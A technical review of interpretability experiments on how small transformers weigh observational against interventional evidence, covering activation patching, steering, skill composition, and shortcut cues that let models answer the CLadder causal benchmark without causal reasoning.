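Some of this follows from how a transformer works. Patching these positions in the first layer is almost the same as typing zeros into the prompt, because nearly everything the later layers read at those positions then comes from the zeros run, so an $R$ near 1 is expected. The exact zero in layer 7 is also expected if the patch replaces the layer's output, because no later layer reads that output.

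After a patch to layer 6, only layer 7, the last layer, can still read the altered positions, yet most of the release survives. Much of the interference therefore seems to enter when layer 7 reads the observational records. Xun argues instead that attention to the records is not what gives them their influence, because attention to them is highest in layer 7, at 56%, and patching there has no effect. But that patch is applied to the layer's output, after the layer has read the records, so it can't test this claim.

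Xun also searched for individual heads and MLPs that carry the effect. Patching the eight best candidates gave an $R$ of 0.20 on held-out worlds, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to +0.67. Their advantage over random sets was 0.25, which could be chance ($p$ = 0.19). Patching them in the other direction, from the run with true records into the run with zeros, restored only 14% of the suppression. Xun found no small circuit, but this isn't strong evidence that none exists, because only eight worlds were usable for the test and the interval for $R$ includes both no effect and two-thirds of the full effect.

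A tester who ablated those eight components would probably find that the model still followed the observed correlation. But deleting some lines from the prompt changes the model's answers, so the ablation result wouldn't show that it can't use interventional evidence. The tester can't work out which components to disable just from knowing which positions matter. Information may leave those positions through many heads, and the same heads may also carry information from the interventional records, so ablating all of them could remove the capability along with the interference. A more targeted ablation would stop later positions from attending to the observational records and leave the heads otherwise intact.

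In other models, a few attention heads can account for much of the effect of evidence. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each either B or C, and measured how the proportion of Bs shifted the model's preference between two unrelated words. Zeroing a single head removed about 91% of the shift with one ordering of the symbols, and zeroing 12 heads removed about 66% with another. Ablating eight heads found with such symbols also reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on an English task that asks which of two claims has more reports supporting it, compared with 0.8 points for matched random heads.

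Li and colleagues score removal by ablation and recovery by patching separately because the two scores can conflict, as they did in Khemais's networks. Xun's patching results show only recovery, so Xun claims that the activations at these positions are sufficient to release the behaviour, not that they are necessary for suppressing it.

### A default towards positive effects

All 50 of Xun's test worlds have a positive effect, so a model that always predicted an increase would get every one right. A set of conflict items whose correct answer is always "yes" has the same flaw. To test whether a model defaults to one answer, Xun took worlds from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions in English based on small numerical models with binary variables. Xun rewrote the models' numbers as records in the symbolic format, without the English. Of the 50 confounded CLadder worlds, 23 have a positive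 effect and 27 have a negative one.

In these worlds $X$ is either 0 or 1, and the predicted effect is the difference between the two predictions for $Y$. Xun then fitted the line

$$\text{predicted effect} = a \times \text{true effect} + b .$$

A perfect model would have $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The interventional-only model had $a = 0.21$ and $b = 0.233$, and the mixed model had $a = 0.76$ and $b = 0.386$. For a true effect of −0.2, these lines predict +0.19 and +0.23, both with the wrong sign.

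Results from individual worlds confirm the default. Of the 27 worlds where the effect was negative, the mixed model gave a positive effect in 25 and the interventional-only model in 24. Because the effects are small, even a perfect reader of the same records would get the sign wrong 19 to 45% of the time, but that would account for errors in at most about 12 of the 27 worlds. The observational-only model had almost no offset, so Xun attributes the default to interventional training in which the effects were always positive. The strength of the default varies between training runs, since a second copy of the mixed model got the sign wrong in only 13 of the negative worlds.

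This weakens the deletion test, because the mixed model's positive predictions after the observational records were deleted could have come from the interventional records or from its default. Two results suggest that the default wasn't the only cause. In the positive CLadder worlds, the mixed model's predictions rose with the size of the true effect (a correlation of 0.53, though only 0.19 in the second copy). A model that Xun trained without records in its prompts gave nearly flat answers, with a slope of 0.018, so training on positive effects does not by itself make a model predict an increase.

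Neither result is conclusive. A better test would delete the observational records and supply interventional records from a world with a negative effect. A model that uses the evidence should then predict a decrease, while one that defaults to a positive answer would still predict an increase. Without that test, we know only that the observational records were suppressing a positive response, not how much that response depended on the interventional evidence.

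### Retraining with random signs

Xun tried to remove the default by retraining both models on worlds where the direction of the effect was random. The confounding changed direction with it, so the observed correlation and the effect still had opposite signs. Xun predicted that $b$ would fall to zero.

On worlds like those in its new training data, the interventional-only model reached a slope ratio of +0.74, up from +0.18 for the original version. A transformer of this size can evidently learn to read the direction of an effect from interventional records. The retrained mixed model scored −0.06, which means its answers were essentially flat. It may have no suppressed skill to release, because the observational records may have kept it from learning one.

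The prediction failed on the CLadder worlds, where the offset $b$ stayed at about 0.21 for both retrained models. Random signs had removed the default only for worlds like those in training, and the models still tended towards a positive effect on unfamiliar ones. Xun does not know why the default persists there, or why it is positive.

The retraining also created a new shortcut. Because the effect always has the opposite sign to the observed correlation, a model could get the direction right by flipping the correlation, without using the interventional records. We can test for this in the CLadder worlds, where the correlation between the observed association and the true effect is only −0.17. Predictions that just flipped the association would have a correlation of at most +0.17 with the true effects. After correcting for the observed association, the interventional-only model's predictions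 had a correlation of +0.37 with the true effects, so flipping can't explain its performance.

But that model had no observational records to flip, so the control matters more for the mixed model, which had them. The mixed model showed no sign of flipping on CLadder. Its predictions followed the observed association (a correlation of +0.66, after correcting for the true effect), and its average slope ratio was −0.66.

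Changing the query values also removed an apparent improvement. With $X$ set to 0 and 1, the retrained interventional-only model predicted a decrease in 30% of the negative worlds, up from 11%. With $X$ set to −1 and 1, it no longer predicted a decrease in any of them, and Xun does not claim an improvement.

*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) reports a learned default in networks that estimate causal effects. When trained on synthetic data, these networks can implicitly assume that confounding is weaker than it is. As in Xun's models, the assumption comes from the training worlds and can bias the estimate for a new world.

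### A larger model and other limits

Xun repeated the main comparison with models of 0.93 billion parameters, about 36 times larger.

| Records in the prompt | Worlds with readable answers | Correct | Flat | Reversed | Average slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 44 | 12 | 18 | 14 | +0.008 |
| Interventional only | 50 | 14 | 33 | 3 | +0.072 |

Reversals were still much more common with mixed records, at 32% against 6%. But the interventional-only model was correct in 41 worlds at the smaller size and gave flat answers in 33 at the larger size. The larger models barely had the capability that the observational records are supposed to suppress. They trained for the same number of steps at half the learning rate, so they may have needed more training. The experiment can't separate that from an effect of size.

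The large mixed model also tended to reverse different worlds from the small one. It gave readable answers on 17 of the worlds that the small model had reversed, and it reversed 6 of those, about as many as expected by chance. Reversals in the small models were stable responses to particular worlds, but in the large model they look more like a general tendency to err.

Another limit is that no user would write these prompts. *Causal Foundation Models (2026)*, a survey of networks trained to estimate causal effects, describes a standard design in which the network receives only observational data as context, so it never has to weigh that data against interventional records. Pretrained language models do encounter both kinds of evidence in ordinary text, but they also have prior knowledge of the subject, which Xun's symbolic worlds exclude by design.

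*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a related gap in a pretrained model, Qwen-14B. A classifier trained on the model's activations could identify the causal direction that the evidence supported, even when the prompt contained no causal verbs, but the model's yes/no answers did not reflect it. The paper attributes the failure to the answering step, not to competition between kinds of evidence. The classifier's success shows only that the activations contain this information, not that the model can use it to answer.

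Someone other than Xun needs to replicate Xun's experiments, using test worlds that have effects in both directions. The August follow-up, *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026), does not provide this replication because it used the same trained model. It confirmed the location of the suppression but fell well short of the release target set in advance.

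## Locating a capability without being able to release it

*Evidence-Type Competition* used patching to trace the suppression to the positions of the observational records. In August 2026, Xun tested whether knowing these positions is enough to correct the model's answers.

A capability is recoverable if the right behaviour returns when a researcher copies in activations from a run that already shows it. This counts as release in the broad sense used so far, but it only helps someone who can already get the right behaviour. A capability is releasable in the stricter sense that matters here if it appears without such a run to copy from, on new items, and without making correct answers wrong. Neither property shows that the located part is necessary, because the model might still show the capability without it.

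### Targets fixed in advance

Xun used the trained mixed model from July and left its weights unchanged. Before each experiment, Xun wrote down the targets and the sentence to publish for each possible outcome, then logged a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The log's dates come from Xun's own records, but the procedure makes it harder to change a target after seeing the results.

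The procedure first uses a detector to identify prompts that need a correction, then uses patching to locate where in the model to make it, and finally edits the activations there, which should release the right answer.

To localize the suppression, Xun repeated the July patch from runs with zeroed records, either at the observational positions in layers 2 and 3 or at those in layers 3 to 5. A release rate of 1 again means that the patch works as well as zeroing the records. The patch's advantage is its release rate minus the rate for patching the other positions in the same layers. Xun required the 97.5% interval for the advantage to lie above 0 and the best site's release rate to be at least 0.5.

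The detector is a small classifier that reads the activations at the observational positions. Xun trained it to fire when zeroing the records would raise the slope by more than 0.05, and capped its firing rate at 2% of outputs on ordinary worlds without confounding.

To release the capability, Xun added a direction to the residual stream at those positions. The direction points from the average activation with true records to the average with zeros. Xun measured success by the offset $b$ from the CLadder test, which is the effect the model predicts when the true effect is zero, and aimed for 0.08 or less.

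| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of patching the observational positions | Interval above 0 | 0.563 (layers 2–3) and 0.854 (layers 3–5), both intervals above 0 |
| Release rate at the best site | At least 0.5 | 0.889 |
| Ordinary outputs on which the detector fired | At most 2% | 6.9 to 7.3% |
| Offset when the detector decides | At most 0.08 | 0.382 |
| Offset when every prompt gets the edit | At most 0.08 | 0.264 |

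### A detector that never fired where it was needed

The detector fired on none of the 2,400 outputs for 50 confounded worlds, which Xun counts as needing correction. The edit therefore never ran on these outputs, and the offset of 0.382 is that of the unedited model. Xun at first recorded that the edit had disturbed the model without helping it, and only the logs of individual outputs revealed the mistake. Anyone who tests a correction with a trigger should report how often the trigger fired on the cases it was meant for.

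The problem did not show up in calibration, where the detector never fired on ordinary validation worlds and caught half of those that needed correcting. But only 9 of the 40 calibration worlds seem to have needed correcting, and each validation set held 8 worlds, so "half" may mean one world out of two.

The 2,400 figure may also overstate the failure. In an earlier check on 50 worlds, zeroing the records changed the slope by at least 0.05 in only 11. If those are the same 50 worlds, the detector should, by its definition, have fired on at most about a fifth of the outputs.

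### What the remaining error measures

To test whether the detector was the only problem, Xun removed it and applied the edit to every prompt. The offset fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and to 0.264 at full strength. A separate direction for each prompt worked no better than one fixed direction for all. Xun concludes that with directions of this kind, the offset levels off far above the target. Going from half to full strength did lower the offset by less than going from zero to half (0.047 against 0.071), but two strengths are too few to establish that it levels off.

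The slope $a$ of the same fitted line raises a more serious doubt. It should have stayed the same or moved towards 1, but it fell from 0.824 to 0.677 and then 0.572. At full strength, both the offset and the slope were at 69% of their starting values, as if the edit had mostly multiplied the model's predictions by 0.69. That would change a wrong prediction of +0.50 to +0.35, which is still wrong. Shrinking the predictions until the offset reached 0.08 would leave a slope of only about 0.17, so the model would hardly respond to the true effect.

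The counts of wrong answers support this interpretation. Among the 27 worlds with a negative effect, reversed answers fell from 25 to 21, but shrinking alone can lower this count by moving some wrong answers inside the 0.05 margin. In the paired comparison of correct answers, one world improved and one got worse.

The offset is also a doubtful measure of suppression. Because of the default towards positive effects, even July's interventional-only model had an offset of 0.233 on the CLadder worlds, although it had no observational records that could suppress anything. The 50 worlds in the August test appear to be the same ones, since there are 27 negative effects and 25 reversals in both papers. If so, a mixed model might still miss the target of 0.08 even if its observational records no longer had any influence on its answers.

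Xun measured the transplant by its release rate on 48 worlds selected from 608, and the added direction by its offset on the other set of 50. Applying the transplant to those 50 worlds would show how far the offset falls when the patch works as intended. If the offset stayed near 0.25, the problem would be with the target rather than the direction.

A transplant could also work where an added direction does not, because an added direction shifts every position equally and so preserves the differences between them. Suppose one unit has activations of 3 and −1 at two observational positions, and 0 at both when the records contain zeros. The transplant sets both activations to 0. Xun's direction subtracts the average change, 1, from each, which gives 2 and −2. Their average is now correct, but they still differ by 4, and a correlation would show up in the differences between records.

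To calculate the direction for a prompt, Xun also had to run the model on that prompt with the records zeroed. That second run already gives the answer, so the experiment is useful as a test of what an added direction can do, but not as a practical way to fix the model.

### Detection and control in pretrained models

The gap between detecting and controlling a behaviour also appears in larger models, but not for every behaviour. Galeone and Ettorre (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared directions in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One direction separates real from invented entities perfectly, but it lies about 83° from the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. For output format, a single direction both detects and switches the format.

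*Detection Without Correction* (2026) added directions that detect made-up answers to the activations of seven models, at six strengths each. None of the 42 combinations turned a made-up answer into a correct one. The directions may accompany the error without causing it, or an edit at one position in one layer may be too crude. A related method repaired some errors in Ravulapalli and Chadha's *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). When a model failed to use a pairing given in its prompt, they steered it towards the pairing that a classifier read from its activations. At two sizes of Pythia, the benefit was negligible early in training and grew later. Decodable information can therefore sometimes be released, but this has to be tested in each case.

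### Skills that work alone but not together

The November 2026 preprint *When Skills Fail to Compose* studies lost skills in pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each skill is a block of 20 learned vectors that researchers insert into the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. The block makes the model transform a string of digits in one way. For example, one block moves the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another replaces even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0, so 66473782 becomes 11100011.

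The researchers trained each block next to operations the model could already perform, such as reversing a string, but never next to another new block. This method comes from *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which reported that separately learned skills can combine without further training.

In the new tests, the models mostly failed when two blocks were in one prompt, with average accuracy on the digit tasks between 0.9 and 6.4%, depending on the model. When the model applied one skill and the researchers fed the output back for the other, accuracy was between 88.2 and 100%. Both skills work, but the model usually can't apply them in a single answer. The second block's content may be a cause, but so may the distance between a block and the digits. Skipping 20 position numbers between them, with nothing inserted, was enough to lose the skill in 63 of 66 trained copies.

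The researchers count the first skill as present if the output equals either the result of that skill alone or the correct result of both. In the example, 66473782 and 11100011 would both count. They treat a skill as lost when fewer than 20% of outputs show it. The measure covers only the output, so a skill counted as lost may still have left its result in the activations. More than half of all outputs matched none of the error types they checked for.

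### Restoring a lost skill from another run

To test whether they could recover the lost skill, the researchers copied the residual stream at one layer from a donor run in which the first skill still worked. They copied it at the input digits, at the "=" sign after them, or both. For each case, defined as one ordered pair of skills in one model and one training run, they chose the donor, layer and positions on one set of inputs and measured accuracy on another. A case counts as restored if accuracy on the combined task rises by at least 10 percentage points and the rise is statistically significant.

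The control was a donor run with a different new skill in place of the first. The table also shows how many restored cases used a donor that had applied only the first skill.

| Model | Restored cases | Restored cases that beat the wrong-skill donor by at least 10 points | Restored cases whose donor applied only the first skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 of 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 of 10 | 5 | 0 |
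| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 2 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | 6 of 8 | 6 | 2 |

The researchers call the analysis exploratory because they settled these rules after some initial runs. Two cases are too few to show that the 7B model differs from the others, but wider searches in that model did little better. Copying at single layers restored one of eight cases, and copying whole bands of layers restored one of five.

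In 12 of the 19 restored cases, the correct answer could be worked out from the donor's answer alone. Suppose the target is the shift followed by the even/odd replacement, which gives 11100011. The donor run applies the shift and then an operation the model had learned earlier, which writes 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones. Its answer is 00011100, so the recipient would only have to flip each digit. Such a transplant may supply a nearly complete answer rather than restore a lost capability.

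In the other seven cases, the donor contributed only the shifted digits (or the equivalent for another skill), and the recipient still had to apply the second skill. These cases are better evidence because they show that the remaining layers can do the second step without a separate call, but they don't show that the failing run had kept the result of the first step.

The researchers also tested necessity by training a classifier to read the task information from as few residual-stream coordinates as possible, then replacing up to 256 of the most informative coordinates with their averages at the "=" sign. The accuracy of the first skill on its own didn't change in any of the 32 cases, so those coordinates weren't necessary for it, even though the classifier could read the task information from them. The model may also have got the information from the digit positions, which the ablation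 didn't change.

Stopping all later positions from reading the second block should have removed its interference, but the first skill stayed lost in all 22 cases tested. Hiding the block leaves a gap of 20 position numbers, which is enough on its own to lose the skill. The same problem could affect an experiment that hides Xun's observational records from later positions, so that experiment would need a control with an empty gap of the same length.

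Further training did make skills combine, but mostly in the pairs used for training. For one set of skills on the 0.5B model, the researchers adjusted the second block using 256 combined examples per training pair. Accuracy reached 90.4% on those pairs but only 10.4% when a new skill came first, up from 5.7% before the training. This looks more like learning to connect particular pairs than uncovering a general ability to combine skills.

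### What the donor may have supplied

A transplant can restore an answer by removing interference, by disturbing the model in a helpful way or by bringing in the answer. An irrelevant donor tests for the effect of disturbance. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) copied activations from the same test item and from different ones. Activations from the same item restored nearly all of the behaviour or more, while those from other items on average moved the answer in the wrong direction. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), the control donor follows the same rule but contains different tokens. If the control donor works as well as the matched donor, the transplant must carry something that doesn't depend on the tokens.

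Patching from a donor whose correct answer differs from the recipient's tests whether the patch copies the answer itself. Suppose the recipient's correct answer is "no" and the donor's is "yes". If the patched model outputs "yes", the patch has probably carried over the donor's answer. If its output changes from a wrong "yes" to "no", the patch has more likely restored something that the model then applied to the recipient's question. The test also needs pairs with the answers reversed, since a patch might make one word more likely regardless of the question.

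Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows how much such controls can change a conclusion. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads damaged calculations with clock times, and restoring one head's normal activation in the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Copying that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying it from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The head had therefore carried general information about the prompt, not the choice to add. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and found no clean transfer of a calculation in any of them.

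The recipient prompt can also provide a control. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copies activations from a prompt that states a constraint openly into a prompt where the model overlooks it, and into a version of that prompt without the constraint. The patch has to change the decision by more than 1 nat in the prompt with the overlooked constraint, and by no more than 1 nat in the version without it. A patch that pushed the model towards one answer regardless of the constraint would probably affect both.

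A researcher can also copy activations from earlier layers, before the donor has computed the answer, so that the recipient has to finish the computation. But if the layer is too early, the patch does little more than replace the prompt.

| Control | Observational records | Digit skills |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant donor | Not run. Xun copied the same donor's activations at other positions, which tests the place but not the content | Run with a wrong-skill donor, which 18 of 19 restored cases beat |
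| Donor with a different answer | Not run | Only in part. In 12 of 19 restored cases, the donor's answer determined the right one |
| Earlier layers | Run in layers 2 to 5 of a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 7 | Not run as a separate control. The researchers chose layers by how much they helped |

The interpretation of Xun's transplant depends heavily on the order of the records in the prompt, because each position in this kind of transformer can use information only from what comes before it. If the observational records come first, the copied activations contain almost nothing but the zeros, so the patch can remove interference but can't bring in an estimate of the effect. If the interventional records come first, the observational positions could already hold such an estimate, and the patch might carry it over. Copying from a zeroed run of a world with the opposite effect would help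 distinguish removed interference from an imported estimate, because an imported estimate should push the recipient's slope in the donor's direction.

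## Causal test sets that shortcuts can pass

To show that an ablation released or destroyed a causal capability, a tester needs questions that a model can answer only by using that capability. Xun wrote such questions in symbols. Researchers who test models in English often use CLadder, the benchmark from which Xun borrowed some worlds. Zhijing Jin and colleagues released it in 2023, and more than 20 other evaluations have used it. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) audited CLadder in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* and found that simple cues in the text are enough to answer most of its questions.

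### A question from each level

CLadder is a program that generates yes/no questions. Each question describes a small causal model in words, usually gives some probabilities, and asks about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual. The program calculates the right answer from the causal model. Because the program can generate new questions, a language model is unlikely to have memorised the ones in a given test.

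In one story in this format, whether a husband sets an alarm clock affects whether his wife sets it, and both affect whether it rings. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) includes an associational question about whether the alarm is less likely to ring when we observe that the husband set it. In the question, he sets the alarm 74% of the time. The chance that he sets it and it rings is 51%, and the chance that he doesn't set it and it rings is 9%. The alarm therefore rings in 0.51/0.74, or 69%, of the cases where he set it and in 0.09/0.26, or 35%, of the others, so the answer is "no".

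Clarke and colleagues give a common template for interventional questions, which supplies the two conditional probabilities directly. In the alarm story, these would be that the alarm rings 35% of the time if the husband hasn't set it and 69% of the time if he has. The question would then be whether setting the alarm will make ringing more likely, and the answer is "yes".

*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) prints a counterfactual question with different numbers, which asks whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring through his wife. This means imagining that he leaves the alarm alone but she reacts as if he had set it. When he hasn't set the alarm, it rings 11% of the time if she hasn't set it either and 60% of the time if she has. She sets it 61% of the time when he hasn't and 1% of the time when he has. The effect through her is therefore

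$$(0.60 - 0.11) \times (0.01 - 0.61) = -0.29,$$

and the answer is "no". (The question also asks the reader to suppose that the 60% is 46%, which doesn't change the answer.)

No confounder links the husband to the clock in this story, so the same two percentages, 35% and 69%, can be used to answer both the associational and the interventional question. A model that can't distinguish observation from intervention would get both right.

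### How well simple features predict the answers

Clarke and colleagues found that this problem extends to nearly all of CLadder's questions about the effect of an action. A model can answer these questions by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the text contains seven probabilities. Other cues come from the way the program builds its questions. In the easy version of the benchmark, effects have consistent directions across all 37 stories with real words, so knowing the story often reveals the answer.

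The clearest case is collider bias, which involves two causes of the same effect. For example, talent and luck may both lead to fame, and may be correlated among famous people even though neither affects the other. In CLadder, the correct answer to whether one cause affects the other is always "yes" if the question contains the word "not" and "no" otherwise.

To measure how well such cues alone predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contains certain words. The table compares its accuracy on questions it was not trained on with that of two language models, one of them tested with and without written reasoning.

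| Question type | Random forest | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | 96.8% | 87.6% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 54.0% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
| Effect on those who received a treatment | 99.0% | 49.8% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 50.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 54.5% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
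| All ten types | 86.8% | 52.1% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

The small Qwen model did far better on the interventional questions than on the associational ones about correlation. The interventional questions take less arithmetic, since they only require comparing two numbers, while a correlation question like the one above requires two divisions first. The gap in scores would be surprising if they measured understanding of causes.

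Qwen's 50.0% on collider bias also looks like constant output. Two other models, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-5.6 Luna, got exactly half of these 432 questions right. A random guesser would get exactly half right only about 4% of the time, but a model that always gives the same answer would do so every time if half the questions contain "not".

The random forest shows that shortcuts exist, but not that a particular language model uses them. Clarke and colleagues think the language models probably learned them from CLadder data, which many public repositories have copied. When they fine-tuned four open models on CLadder questions, accuracy started between 52% and 64% and rose to over 80% with 2,000 examples and over 94% with 16,000. The 3-billion-parameter model learned about as quickly as the 32-billion-parameter one. Shortcut learning would explain this, but so would the task being easy to learn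 without shortcuts.

The shortcut explanation is weakest for deterministic counterfactuals, whose worlds follow fixed rules. The random forest scored no better than guessing on them, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. GPT-5.5 may have used a cue that the random forest couldn't, but Clarke and colleagues have not shown that a simple cue is enough to answer these questions.

### Removing the information a solution needs

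Each CLadder question begins with one statement that rules out unmentioned causes and another that describes what affects what. A formal solution generally needs both, because the same probabilities can arise from different causal models with different effects. When Clarke and colleagues deleted each statement separately and then both together, accuracy across five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

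They then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but remained 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. That baseline is slightly too low, since some questions concern two causes that don't affect each other, and a reader who understands the causal description can answer those without numbers. Still, the result means that models can often find the answer when they can't calculate it.

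If a model scores 80% with the causal description and 77% without it, the description adds only 3 points, so the score can't distinguish a model that uses the description from one that ignores it. The small difference isn't evidence that the capability is absent, because a model might be able to use the description but rarely need to. An ablation that only stopped the model from using the description would lower the score by about 3 points, and a tester would probably conclude that it had no effect.

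Clarke and colleagues also deleted single tokens from questions about how likely something is overall, and ran each version on GPT-5.2 100 times. GPT-5.2 always got one question right, but almost always got it wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It got a nearly identical question right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%. On a yes/no question, anything that reverses a consistently wrong answer produces such a rise, so the same rise after ablating a head would look like the release of a suppressed capability even if the ablation had only reversed the answer. A claim of release therefore needs gains across many questions, both those with the answer "yes" and those with the answer "no".

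The last part of the audit, which used a separate benchmark of counterfactual questions called CounterBench, is harder to interpret. Every commercial model scored between 48.6 and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that what the models learned from CLadder doesn't transfer. However, the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so at least some shortcuts transfer. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning also scored only 52.1%, oddly close to Qwen2.5-3B's 50.5%. Scores this uniform could come from models giving the same answer every time or from a problem with the prompt, and each model's share of "yes" answers would help to check.

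### A transformer that answered held-out causal questions

A better-controlled test is possible when the researchers also control the training data. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a 12-layer transformer on text in an artificial language that describes causal models. Each causal model has four variables, and variable $j$ has the value

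$$V_j = w_{jj} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} V_i + U_j ,$$

where $U_j$ is random noise and every weight $w$ is −1, 0 or 1. There are ten weights, so there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, causal models. Each has a four-letter name.

The text contains data strings and inference strings. A data string contains the name of a causal model, the values to which up to two of its variables are set, and the resulting values in one noisy sample. An inference string contains the name of a causal model, one or two observations, and the exact mean and standard deviation that each variable would have had under up to two interventions. For example, suppose that $V_2 = V_1 + U_2$, where $U_2$ is noise, and that we observe $V_1 = 1$ and $V_2 = 1.3$. The noise must have been 0.3, so if $V_1$ had been set to −2, $V_2$ would have been −1.7.

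For 1,000 of the causal models, the training set contained only data strings, which included interventional data. The held-out questions were counterfactuals about these models. To answer them, the transformer had to infer the weights from noisy samples and then apply a method of counterfactual inference it had learned on other causal models.

On the held-out questions, the transformer's predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.017 for causal models where it had seen both kinds of string. Always answering with the overall average gave an error of 2.237. The answers are in steps of 0.1, so an average error of 0.016 means at least 84% were exactly right.

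The usual shortcuts would not produce this accuracy. Suppose $V_1$ raises both $V_2$ and $V_3$, which don't affect each other. A high observed $V_2$ suggests a high $V_3$, but setting $V_2$ to a high value reveals nothing about $V_3$. A transformer that treated the two cases alike would make large errors. Butkus and Kriegeskorte say the names are arbitrary, so the transformer shouldn't be able to infer the weights from them. One could check this by testing it on names for which it has seen no strings, where it should do no better than the overall average.

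### Decoding and editing the causal model

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each of a causal model's weights from the transformer's residual stream at the last letter of the causal model's name. They trained the probes on 57,049 causal models and tested them on 1,000 others. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. In layer 7, the probes identified $w_{11}$ essentially every time, $w_{12}$ 76% of the time and $w_{14}$ only 45% of the time.

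The transformer must have information about those weights despite the low figures, because its answers are nearly exact. The information may be at another position or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In a thread about the conference paper, Butkus (2025) mentions also using MLP probes, which can detect more complex patterns. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

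To test whether the transformer uses the information that the probes decode, Butkus and Kriegeskorte edited its activations. In their example, the causal model has no link from $V_1$ to $V_2$, so $w_{12} = 0$. The query gives observed values of −0.8 for $V_1$ and −0.3 for $V_4$, and the transformer has to predict what would have happened if $V_3$ had been set to 0.9. They adjusted the layer 3 activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded $w_{12}$ as 1, and left the transformer's weights unchanged. If no other observation bears on $V_2$, the new link should lower $V_2$ by 0.8. After the edit, the transformer's predictions matched the values calculated for the altered causal model.

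This is much better evidence than decoding alone, because the edit changed the answer in the way the altered causal model requires. However, they made the edit in layer 3, where the linear probe identified $w_{12}$ only 40% of the time, barely better than guessing, and that needs explaining. A single example also can't show how often such edits succeed. The conference paper's abstract reports "predictable effects" more generally, and Butkus says the full paper gives more quantitative results.

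The experiment shows that next-token prediction can produce a real causal capability, at least in a small artificial world. Butkus lists whether this extends to ordinary language models as an open question. The held-out causal models also come from the same four-variable family as the rest, so success on them doesn't show that the transformer could handle a new kind of causal structure.

### Building questions without the shortcuts

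A better test for a language model could use scenarios that differ only in the fact that determines the causal answer. For example, a story could give the exam pass rates of pupils with and without a tutor, then explain how pupils got one. The table shows four versions.

| Pass rate with and without a tutor | Who had a tutor | Were pupils with a tutor more likely to pass? | Would giving everyone a tutor raise the pass rate? |
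|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | Mostly weaker pupils. Among equally able pupils, those with a tutor passed more often | No | Yes |
| 40% and 60% | Pupils picked by a coin toss | No | No |
| 60% and 40% | Mostly stronger pupils. Among equally able pupils, those with a tutor passed less often | Yes | No |
| 60% and 40% | Pupils picked by a coin toss | Yes | Yes |

Each version has an associational and an interventional question. The first and third are conflict items, and the other two are agreement items. The numbers in the first row could arise, for example, if weaker pupils pass 30% of the time with a tutor and 20% without, stronger pupils pass 80% with a tutor and 70% without, and weaker pupils make up four-fifths of the tutored group and one-fifth of the untutored group. If the tutored and untutored groups are the same size, 55% of all pupils would pass if everyone had a tutor, and 45%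 would pass if nobody did.

Three shortcuts each get half of the interventional questions right: always answering "yes", following the association, and relying on the belief that tutors help. The 50 test worlds in *Evidence-Type Competition* were not balanced this way.

Prior beliefs matter most for questions like these. *Caliper* (2026), which probes how far models rely on familiar words instead of causal structure, tested five models on the same ten question types as CLadder. Average accuracy on questions about the effect of an action fell from 72.0% to 61.3% between its two conditions. The differences for the three associational question types were indistinguishable from zero. The paper's explanation is that models can memorise causal claims such as "smoking causes cancer" from their training text. Some versions of the tutor story should therefore use invented names for the treatment and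 the outcome.

The design also makes it easy to remove the information needed to answer the questions. Without the explanation of who had a tutor, the first two versions are identical, so a model that gives them the same answer must get exactly one of the two interventional questions right. A score above 50% on the shortened set would mean the tester made a mistake in building it. To keep the length the same, the tester can replace the explanation with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the school's sports hall.

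A model could still pass by following the percentages whenever the phrase "coin toss" appears and reversing them otherwise. So the set needs other agreement items, such as stories where weaker pupils were more likely to have a tutor but having one still lowered the pass rate among equally able pupils. Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public data. If a random forest trained on part of the new set scores well above 50% on the rest, the set still contains a usable cue. They also suggest keeping the generator and its questions private, so language models can't learn its patterns in training.

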